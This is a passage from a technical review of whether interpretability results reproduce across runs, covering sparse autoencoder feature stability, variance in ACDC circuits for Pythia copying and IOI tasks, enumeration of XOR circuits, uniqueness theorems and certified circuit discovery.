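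Dictionaries can take much longer to become alike than to reach their best reconstruction. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, Liu found that reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the dictionaries were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. Restarting dead features during training raised the similarity to 0.89 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of runs without restarts.

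*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) reports the same pattern in SAEs trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of chance. With longer training the directions agreed, but measures of whether matched features were active together and had similar effects lagged behind. Lim and colleagues' stable features did respond to the same tokens by the end of training, though they note that this does not establish that matched features play the same causal role.

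## Testing whether circuits and features that differ do the same work

Two circuits with few edges in common may still produce the same outputs, and two features with nearly the same direction may affect a network differently. Researchers have to test this by running both circuits on the same inputs, or removing the features one at a time, and comparing the results.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

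Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for a simple copying task. Each prompt is a list of random words: five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with new ones, so the model has no repetition to use.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used prompts from five conditions. In each of the first four, all the words came from a single frequency band, based on how often they appear in the Pythia models' training text. The fifth mixed the bands in their natural proportions. The researchers kept the task the same and matched word lengths across bands. They drew three samples of prompts per condition and ran ACDC on each sample in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Within a model, every run used the same ablation and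 threshold.

Accuracy in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts the target, with resample ablation applied to everything outside it.

| Pythia model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
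| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, a circuit extracted for rare words and one extracted for common words have a Jaccard index of about 0.37, but two circuits for the same frequency band overlap hardly more. Frequency has a detectable effect on which edges ACDC selects, but the effect is tiny compared with the variation between samples. An analyst who extracted only one circuit per band might mistake that variation for evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialised for certain bands but work nearly as well on other bands as on their own.

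The largest model has an exception that isn't visible in the averages. Its circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common ones, but its circuits from the common bands were only 72% accurate on the rare ones. Circuits from the rare bands average about 83% on their own words, so the common-word circuits seem to lack something needed for rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the other circuits' edges. Consistent with this, the larger circuits do at least as well on common words too. The asymmetry mostly reversed when they repeated the study with subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

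### The shared core

Bayat Makou and colleagues also counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. The edges found in at least three recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The equivalent set of edges for subject–verb agreement recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models.

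Bayat Makou and colleagues then added each band's remaining edges to the strict core (the edges found in all five conditions). In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the other bands, which is 97% as much. The lowest such ratio was 81%, in the smallest model. Adding random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03. They conclude that edges specific to one band help all bands about equally.

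The numbers don't quite support this. In every model, the gain on a circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The added edges therefore probably included everything outside the strict core, even edges that two, three or four conditions share, which should help other bands. Edges found in only one condition add almost nothing to the majority core. About nine in ten of them also appeared in only one of the three samples, so they look more like noise from ACDC's pruning than generally useful parts of the model.

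### Swapping internal states

Similar accuracy does not show that the model's internal states are similar. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, inserted it into a run on another, and checked whether the model then predicted the first prompt's target. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

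This is weaker evidence than it appears. The best layer was always in the last quarter of the network, and swaps in the first three layers never worked. By the late layers, the last position probably already holds the target word, so the swap would succeed even if the model had computed that word by a different mechanism in each band.

### A case with two known mechanisms

To check that the transfer tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a query and copy the token that followed it. After the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer the query from a table it memorised in training. Ablating attention heads and MLP blocks separately confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules.

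In those six, circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The tests can therefore distinguish copying from memorised lookup, but two variants of copying inside one pretrained model would be much harder to separate. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that their transfer test would usually detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band. However, two different mechanisms could be equally accurate on every band, and the test would then miss the difference.

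### Edges or whole components

All these accuracies come from edge-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation also keeps the selected components' other outgoing edges. In the largest model, the strict core is 12% accurate at the edge level and about 97% accurate at the source level. Across the five models, the two accuracies differ by 22 to 85 percentage points.

Source-level evaluation would have made the strict core look like an almost complete circuit, which is why Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level evaluation. The gap between the two evaluations also suggests that the strict core has most of the components it needs and mainly lacks connections between them.

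### Agreement prompt by prompt

Mahale calls phantom specialization the strongest objection to the multiverse study of IOI circuits. If all those circuits do the same work, it matters less that they have different edges. To test this, Mahale recorded which prompts each circuit got right and compared the circuits in pairs. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was only 0.015.

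Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Suppose two circuits are each right on 90 of 100 prompts. With unrelated errors, both would be right on about 81 prompts and both wrong on 1, so they would agree on 82. If they do agree on 82, kappa is 0. If they agree on 91, it is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and if they fail on exactly the same ten prompts, it is 1.

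Mahale's figures imply a chance agreement of 59.7%, almost the same as the observed 60.3%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

### Whether the two results conflict

The measurements are similar, although the conclusions sound contradictory. In an appendix, Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Kappa was near zero for pairs from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands. At their average accuracies, the circuits would agree on about 79% to 93% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The high raw agreement is therefore evidence of little more than the circuits' accuracy.

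The lower kappa for circuits from the same band is strange. One possible reason is that each sample had its own test prompts. If the calculation compared results on different prompts, kappa would be near zero however the circuits behaved. Mahale's kappa might have the same problem, since the seed selects the prompts and the paper does not specify whether both circuits in a pair ran on the same ones. With five seeds, about four fifths of pairs have different seeds. If kappa is zero for those pairs, it would be around 0.07 for the rest, which is still low.

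Very small circuits also lower the raw agreement. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 edges, and accuracy at the low end is 51%, about the same as guessing between the two names. These circuits barely perform the task, so they are weak evidence about whether working circuits are equivalent. But they can't explain the low kappa, which stays between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, even though accuracy reaches 95% and agreement 92% among larger circuits.

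For accurate circuits, kappa depends almost entirely on the few prompts that one of them gets wrong. Suppose two circuits use the same mechanism, a fifth of prompts are borderline, and each circuit fails on a random quarter of those. Both are 95% accurate, but kappa is only 0.21, so a value near 0.2 is compatible with a shared mechanism. Mahale's values are lower, so if the circuits were tested on the same prompts, they show little tendency to fail on the same ones.

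Two circuits can be equally accurate for unrelated reasons, so comparing the probabilities they give the right answer is more informative than comparing whether their answers are right or wrong. Bayat Makou and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.77 between the probabilities from a band's own circuits and those from other bands' circuits. This suggests that the circuits have a good deal in common but are not identical.

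The most important difference between the studies is what they varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method and settings fixed, whereas Mahale changed nearly every setting. Bayat Makou and colleagues' comparison of ACDC with EAP-IG suggests that the equivalence has limits. With the same number of edges, EAP-IG's circuits in the four larger models were only 2% to 15% accurate, while ACDC's were 88% to 96% accurate. In the three largest models, ACDC's circuits also fell to near-chance accuracy under zero ablation.

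The results are therefore compatible. Rerunning one method on new words can return circuits with different edges but about the same accuracy, while changing the method's settings can return circuits that perform differently or fail. Neither study shows that its circuits respond similarly to individual prompts, so Bayat Makou and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that their circuits "implement the same computation".

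### Removing stable and unstable features

Researchers can test the effect of an SAE feature by removing it and measuring what changes. In their GPT-2 experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues did this for the features that reappeared in nearly every retrained SAE and for those that reappeared in almost none.

They set the coefficients of randomly chosen features to zero and measured how much of the variance in the activations the SAE still explained. They also inserted the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. They repeated the random choice ten times for each number of features removed.

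Removing unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or prediction, while removing a quarter as many stable features damaged both much more. Stable features also made up about 52% of the dictionary and unstable ones about 10%, so most of this SAE's contribution to reconstruction and prediction comes from features that another run would probably find.

However, these are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that is seldom active could matter a lot for one rare kind of input and still barely change the average loss. The experiment also did not test whether a stable feature and its match in another SAE have the same effect.

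### Removing a feature and its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds for each of three combinations of model, layer and SAE width. Li then sampled 128 features from every SAE and used one-to-one matching to find each feature's partner in the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per combination.

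For each pair, Li removed the first feature's contribution at one layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in its output, $\delta$. Removing the partner from the original activations gave a second change, $\delta'$. The pair passes if

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over 500 images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. In other words, the difference between the two changes must be at most half the size of the first change.

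| Setting | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 features | 12% | 304 of 512 | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 features | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 features | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 | 368 of 640 |

A strong match has a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder weights. No weaker match passed in any of these settings. Pairs very rarely pass by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

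A cosine of 0.7 is too low to ensure a similar effect, and a formula in the paper helps explain why. At the layer where the features act, the relative error between their contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between their coefficients across all image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall sizes of those coefficients. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the smallest possible error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, which is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.7 would therefore have an error of at least 0.51 even if they were always active together.

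Later layers can shrink or magnify this error, but it predicts the result well. Li found that the prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. One pair had a small error at the layer (0.178) but failed at the output (0.451), and the mismatch persisted on new images.

A feature without a good match might be spread over several features in the other SAE. Li tried replacing each feature with the best combination of up to eight features, and then with a weighted sum of all of them. In the third setting, the number of passes rose only from 1,790 to 1,795 with the combinations and to 1,852 with the weighted sums. This does not rule out the reproducible subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found, because two SAEs can use the same set of directions but activate them on different inputs.

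The range from 12% to 70% depends heavily on the setting. The SAEs trained for the fewest passes averaged 552 features active at once, compared with 76 for those trained for the most, and dense SAEs also agreed less across seeds in the language-model studies. Li trained each SAE with many passes over only 4,000 images, which contain about a million patches at most. More varied data might raise all three figures.

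### Measuring both features at the same token

Li compared changes over every patch of every image. In language models, researchers often remove a feature only at the token where it is most active. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) matched features between two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same language model and found that even those with nearly identical directions were often most active at different tokens. A difference in their measured effects could therefore come from the text around those tokens.

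Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights and changed one training choice in each. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature had the same peak token in two of these SAEs 13.9% of the time. Picking at random from the tokens where the feature was active would produce a match 3.5% of the time.

Noël then measured how much of the variation in effects came from SAEs disagreeing about particular features. The share was 7.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B with each SAE measured at its own peak tokens. Measuring all six SAEs at the same tokens reduced it to 0.0% and 2.4%, so most of the apparent disagreement came from the choice of token.

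This comparison covers only 93 features in the first model and 53 in the second, because each feature had to be active at a common token in all six SAEs, a requirement that favours features that agree. More text would not solve the problem of different peaks. The peaks coincided 18.1% of the time on a quarter of the text, and less often on the full text. A peak depends on one extreme value, so two features can be active on nearly the same tokens but peak on different ones.

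### Which level of description is stable

Averaging over many features can also hide changes in a circuit. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) use circuits of SAE features to steer a language model, for example away from toxic replies. They connect two features in successive SAE layers if both are active on the same input and their directions are similar, then keep the connections more common on toxic prompts than on harmless ones. At each layer, they average the directions of the features that still have a connection and add a multiple of this average, called a steering vector, to the model's activations.

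The steering vector can be much more stable than the connections that determine which features it averages. A feature with five connections stays in the average until it loses all five. Replacing features may also change the average little if the new features point in similar directions to the old ones. Suppose two runs each average 20 feature directions of equal length, any two different directions have a cosine of 0.3, and the runs share 10 features. The Jaccard index of the two feature sets is 10/30 = 0.33, but the cosine between the two averages is 0.95. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence for any particular connection, and Saadatinia and colleagues do not claim that each connection is causal.

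Components can also be more stable than edges. In the largest Pythia model, two circuits for the copying task had a Jaccard index below 0.4. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 25 attention heads in that model that attend from the last position to the target word, and all 25 belong to the strict core.

| Study | What changed | What varied | What stayed similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Words in the prompts | Edges | Copying heads and average accuracy |
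| Mahale | Most analytic settings | Edges, accuracy and results on individual prompts | Little at any level |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | SAE seed | Directions with little average effect | Directions that do most of the reconstruction |
| Li | SAE seed | Effects of 30% to 88% of matched features | Directions and effects of the rest |
| Noël | One SAE training choice | Tokens where features peak | Effects at shared tokens |

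Effects are not always more stable than the parts that produce them. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed Li's test, even though their directions were similar enough for most studies to count each pair as the same feature.

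## Uniqueness theorems and models whose true answer is known

Rerunning a method on a language model shows how much the results vary, but not which result is right, because nobody knows the model's true circuits or features. In a toy model, researchers can check every possible circuit, or build the activations from features they chose. They can also prove theorems about what a method would return given unlimited data.

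### Noise and non-identifiability

Suppose an analyst wants to know two numbers, $a$ and $b$, but can only measure their sum, with some noise. With enough measurements, the analyst can reduce the noise and learn that the sum is 10, but still can't tell whether the numbers are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. This remaining uncertainty, which more measurements of the sum can't resolve, is called non-identifiability.

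Rerunning the analysis doesn't reliably reveal the difference. A program that starts from a random guess might return a different pair on each run, but one that picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares returns 5 and 5 every time.

Results can also vary because SAE training runs get stuck in different local minima, which more data may not fix. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features in their GPT-2 SAEs fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining instability, but non-identifiability and local minima both could.

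### Every circuit in a tiny network

Before their bootstrap experiments, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided noise and search problems by checking every possibility in very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subgraph that connected the inputs to the output, with the rest of the network deleted, and found that 85 of these circuits gave the right answer every time.

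They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. To test a candidate neuron, they recorded its activation on one input, inserted it into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With only two algorithms for XOR, they found 159 placements in the network that passed every test. Both algorithms had such placements, so they could not tell from these tests which one the network used.

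XOR has only four possible inputs, so a shortage of data cannot explain these results. The criteria themselves don't single out one answer.

The number of interpretations exaggerates the problem. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations, many of which differ only in how a gate would respond to inputs it never receives. For example, one neuron takes input from a NAND neuron (1 unless both inputs are 1) and a NOR neuron (1 only if both are 0). Whenever NOR is 1, NAND is 1 too, so "NAND or NOR" always equals NAND, but the list counts the two descriptions separately. Six interpretations remain if they count as different only when some neuron has a different value on at least one of the four inputs.

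Those six differ in the activation cut-off the analyst uses to separate 0 from 1. One neuron's activation falls as more of the inputs are 1, so it has three levels. The neuron computes NAND with a low cut-off and NOR with a high one. The consistency test gives no reason to prefer either cut-off.

Some of the 85 circuits probably also consist of a smaller circuit plus a few harmless connections. Choosing the smallest circuits would remove these, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for sparsity did not identify a single explanation in their experiments.

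Larger networks had many more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but training to a much lower loss barely did. A language model performs far more than four tasks at once, so it might have fewer explanations per task than its size suggests, though nobody has shown this.

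Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all its circuits, but its last few layers contained 3,209 valid ones. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, so the network has at least 3,209 circuits.

These experiments tested circuits leniently, comparing only their outputs. A stricter test might rule out many of them, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model to check whether the same problem exists there. The Pythia copying circuits shared few edges but were about equally accurate, which is what one would expect if it does, but this doesn't prove it.

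### A convergence theorem that assumes uniqueness

The convergence theorem of Ghosh and colleagues compares an SAE trained on $N$ activations, $\hat\theta_{1,N}$, with one trained on a random fraction $q$ of them, $\hat\theta_{q,N}$. The distance between two SAEs' decoders is

$$d_D(\theta, \theta') = \min_P \left\| \bar D(\theta) - \bar D(\theta')P \right\|_F,$$

where the columns of $\bar D$ are feature directions of length 1, $P$ reorders them, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is zero when the dictionaries are identical apart from their order. The theorem states that for any fixed $q > 0$, this distance and the corresponding one for encoders approach zero in probability as $N$ grows. It needs four assumptions:

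- Both runs use the same architecture and training objective, and their data come from the same distribution.
- As the samples grow, the average loss on each sample approaches the expected loss over all possible data, for every setting of the weights at once.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
- All the SAEs with the lowest expected loss have the same features, apart from their order, and any SAE with clearly different features has a clearly higher loss.

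In the proof, the first two assumptions imply that both runs end up minimising the same function. The third implies that both approach a minimum of it, and the fourth that every minimum has the same features, so the runs must approach each other.

The fourth assumption is that the best solution is unique. Without it, the argument shows only that both runs approach the lowest possible loss. They could reach different solutions, just as 3 + 7 and 4 + 6 both equal 10. The theorem still helps separate what more data can achieve from what it can't, but it gives no reason to believe that SAE features are unique.

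The third assumption is also doubtful because SAE training has many local minima. If all four assumptions held for the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of unstable features should approach zero with enough data. The plateau at 8% suggests that the third or fourth assumption fails for these SAEs, unless the share starts falling again well beyond 10 billion tokens. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it can't be used to work out how much data is enough.

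### When sparsity singles out one dictionary

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives uniqueness from assumptions about the data. In its model, a list $x$ gives the strengths of $n$ true features, and the network stores them as $x_p = W_p x$, where each column of $W_p$ is one feature's direction. The network has fewer dimensions than features, so the directions must overlap. Each feature is inactive with probability $S$. The SAE uses the same weights to encode and decode, with no offsets or sparsity penalty.

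They prove that, as $S$ approaches 1, the true directions are the only solution with the lowest loss, apart from their order, provided that the SAE has exactly $n$ features and no two true directions have a positive inner product. This is because two extremely rare features are almost never active together, so nearly every nonzero activation points along a single true direction.

SAEs used in practice are far from meeting these conditions. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ directions can have inner products with each other that are all zero or negative. That allows 1,536 features in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, less than a tenth of the 16,384 in the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained. Those SAEs also used 64 features at a time, while the conditions require about one.

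With less sparsity, an SAE that has the right directions can still give the wrong coefficients. Suppose two features with opposite directions are active at strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The activation contains only the difference, so the SAE gives one feature a coefficient of 0.2 and the other zero. No method could recover the true strengths from that activation alone, because a single feature with a strength of 0.2 would produce the same activation.

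### One plane, many pairs of directions

A similar ambiguity can affect the directions themselves. Take a plane inside the activation space, and let one SAE have the features $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1)$. Let another have the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, $b_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $b_2 = (-0.71, 0.71)$. Both can reconstruct the point $(1, 3)$ exactly:

$$(1, 3) = 1\,a_1 + 3\,a_2 \approx 2.83\,b_1 + 1.41\,b_2.$$

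Each SAE uses two features with positive coefficients. If the data fill the plane evenly, neither pair of features has an advantage, and the seed could decide which pair training finds. (SAE coefficients can't be negative, so covering the whole plane would also take the opposite directions.) If every data point instead lies along $a_1$ or $a_2$, the first SAE needs one feature per point and the second needs two. Sparsity then favors the first SAE, which is why extreme sparsity leads to a unique answer.

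In two dimensions, $a_1$ and $b_1$ have a cosine of 0.71, so they would narrowly pass the usual 0.7 threshold for counting as the same feature. In four dimensions, each new direction can be an equal mixture of all four old ones, with a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 to each. None of the features would then match, although both SAEs describe the same space.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their GPT-2 SAEs. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in another SAE, but the region that contained them did. The main directions along which one SAE's unstable features varied described another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable features in one SAE from their directions also worked nearly as well on the others.

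That region is still large, however, because the unstable features effectively spread over 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. The figure for stable features is about 80%, but part of this difference may exist only because there are fewer unstable features. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would capture about 63% of any set of directions on average, so overlap between large subspaces is weak evidence. Overlap between the few most important directions is more convincing.

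To test whether basis ambiguity could produce this pattern, they built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. The SAEs still recovered some of the 20 features' shared structure, since their subspaces were more similar across seeds than random subspaces.

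Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the 20 true directions using a different method, clustering data points in which only one unstable feature was active. The data therefore contained some information about these directions that SAE training had failed to use. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment shows one way instability can arise, and that some unstable features in real models may arise differently.

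*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a related explanation for concepts that vary continuously. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and concepts such as temperature and age also form smooth, curved shapes, called manifolds. An SAE can represent a manifold with a few features that span the space around it, or with many features that each cover a small part. A curve can be divided in many ways, so one SAE might have a feature for the early 1990s and another for the late 1990s, while a second SAE splits the decade elsewhere. Different seeds could then produce different but equally valid features.

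One study tested how SAEs represent curves, using artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. With about four active features, a compact group of features could describe each shape. With fewer, the shapes were split across unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant features became active at once. SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B seemed to have the same redundancy, since they needed many more features than a shape had dimensions. These results make it plausible that seeds differ because they divide the same curve differently, but the study didn't test this directly.

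Both accounts suggest comparing groups of features across runs as well as individual ones. Bhalla and colleagues also prove that a small group can capture a shape if the reconstruction is good and the dictionary's directions overlap little. But they assume that the dictionary already contains a group spanning the right space, so the theorem doesn't show that training will find one.

### A lower loss with the wrong features

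In these cases, several answers do equally well. A wrong answer can also do better than the true one, as *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows for SAEs that are allowed too few active features at once.

Their proof includes an example in which a feature $f_1$ is active alone on 40% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on another 40%, always with a strength of 1, and the SAE may use only one feature per input. With the true directions, the SAE reconstructs $f_1$ perfectly when it is alone but misses one feature when both are active, which gives a squared error of 1 on those inputs and an average of 0.4 over all inputs. If the SAE replaces the direction of $f_1$ with a mixture of 60% $f_1$ and 40% $f_2$, the error is 0.31 when $f_1$ is alone and 0.08 when both are active, for an average of 0.15. A dictionary with one direction for $f_1$ and another for $f_1 + f_2$ would reduce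 the error to zero.

The proof extends to any number of true features at right angles to each other. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss, because mixing a little of one feature into another lowers it. More data or a better optimiser would not fix this, and could even make the features worse by bringing training closer to the wrong solution.

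Their experiments agree with the theory. In one experiment, an average of two out of five true features were active at a time, and one feature tended to occur with each of the others. They initialized an SAE with the true features but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. Training then mixed that one feature into the other four. When they made it tend to occur without the others, training mixed in a negative amount of it instead.

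A larger experiment had 50 true features, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to five active features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. An analyst who picked the dictionary with the lower error would therefore reject the true one.

Different seeds would probably agree on at least some of these wrong features, since the correlations that determine the mixing are in the data. This is an inference, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not match features between runs. They trained five seeds in some of their toy experiments and three on language models, but used them to average overall scores. The inference is strongest when the limit is only slightly too low. With a very low limit, there may be many equally good ways to mix the features, and the seeds could disagree.

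This possibility matters because lowering the limit also tends to make features more stable. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 62% of features were stable and 5% unstable with 32 active at once, compared with 50% and 12% with 80. Nobody knows the right number for GPT-2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that it is 200 to 250 for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, based partly on how well small sets of SAE features could detect known concepts. They also find that most public SAEs use fewer than 100. If the right number for GPT-2 is above 80, choosing the setting with the most agreement between seeds would select features that are further from the true ones.

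Lower reconstruction error can also accompany worse feature recovery. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 known features, using three seeds per setting. With four active features, the SAEs recovered all 22 (cosine similarity of at least 0.9) on every seed. With 13, their reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but they recovered only 11% of the features on average. In one well-trained SAE, two of the 22 features that closely matched a true feature's direction never became active when that true feature was present.

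### Stable or unstable, right or wrong

Stability and correctness can therefore occur in any combination, though the evidence for each is uneven.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Stable and right | The 80 artificial features in unrelated directions, which SAEs recovered almost perfectly with every seed |
| Stable and wrong | Features that an SAE mixes because it may use too few at once, if seeds mix them in the same way |
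| Unstable and right | The 85 XOR circuits, if a search picked one at random on each run |
| Unstable and wrong | The IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B, which varied across bootstrap samples and often disagreed with the full model |

Each of the 85 XOR circuits computes XOR perfectly, but they conflict as accounts of which neurons the network relies on when all its neurons are present. We can't tell from the circuits' outputs which account, if any, is correct.

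## Methods designed to make runs agree

Some methods try to make runs agree by reducing noise in the calculation, as Wu and colleagues did by computing edge scores more exactly in CEAP. Others leave out whatever varies between runs. A method can also give every run the same starting point or the same preference for certain solutions, which can produce agreement that depends little on the data. All of these can raise an overlap score, so a higher score alone doesn't show that anything else has improved.

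### Leaving out borderline components

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, added a voting procedure to existing circuit discovery algorithms. It has four steps:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times to estimate each component's inclusion probability, the chance that a run selects it.
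4. Keep a component if this probability is above a threshold $\tau$, reject it if the probability is below $1-\tau$, and otherwise abstain.

With $\tau = 0.95$, the final circuit includes a component that 995 runs selected but not one that 600 runs selected. An ordinary cut-off might well include both.

The random deletions also allow a proof about changes to the dataset. Suppose someone replaces $r$ examples. A run can notice the change only if at least one of those examples survives deletion, and the chance that none survives is $p_{\text{del}}^r$. The replacement can therefore change an inclusion probability by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ will stay at or above one half if

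$$\tau - (1 - p_{\text{del}}^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}.$$

Adding or removing examples works the same way. For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used 50 images per class with $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. The formula gives 1.17, so the certificate covers a change to one image but not a new sample, which would change all 50.

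Their theorem states that a component in the circuit would remain there after the change, but the proof shows only that most runs would still select it. With these settings, replacing one image could lower an inclusion probability from 0.96 to 0.56. The procedure would then abstain, and the component would drop out of the circuit. The proof does rule out the procedure switching from keeping a component to rejecting it.

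For GPT-2 small, the certificates cover up to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts, but they require a deletion probability of 0.99, so a run has one prompt on average and none 37% of the time. An edge must appear in more than 85% of runs to be kept, so no edge could qualify if empty samples counted as empty circuits. The paper doesn't explain how it handles empty samples. If it ignores them, the surviving edges are mostly those that EAP-IG would select from almost any single prompt, and edges meet that condition more easily when the prompts are all alike.

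### What certification improves

Anani and colleagues ran the whole procedure 40 times on each of 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The circuits for a class had a mean Jaccard index of 0.973. This figure is not comparable to the 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found with bootstrap samples, because all 40 runs used the same images and differed only in the random deletions. The result therefore mainly shows that 1,000 deletions are enough to estimate the inclusion probabilities. The original algorithm ranks components by their average scores and has no random step, so it would presumably score 1 on this test.

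In a harder test, Anani and colleagues repeated the circuit discovery on other collections of images of the same classes. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than uncertified ones did. However, they made this comparison at the circuit size where certification had the largest advantage in accuracy, so the result may overstate the benefit of certification.

The accuracy gains look impressive for ResNet-101, an image classifier. The table shows the best result at any circuit size under zero ablation.

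| Images | Full network | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because classifiers get them wrong | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV, objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% | 93% |
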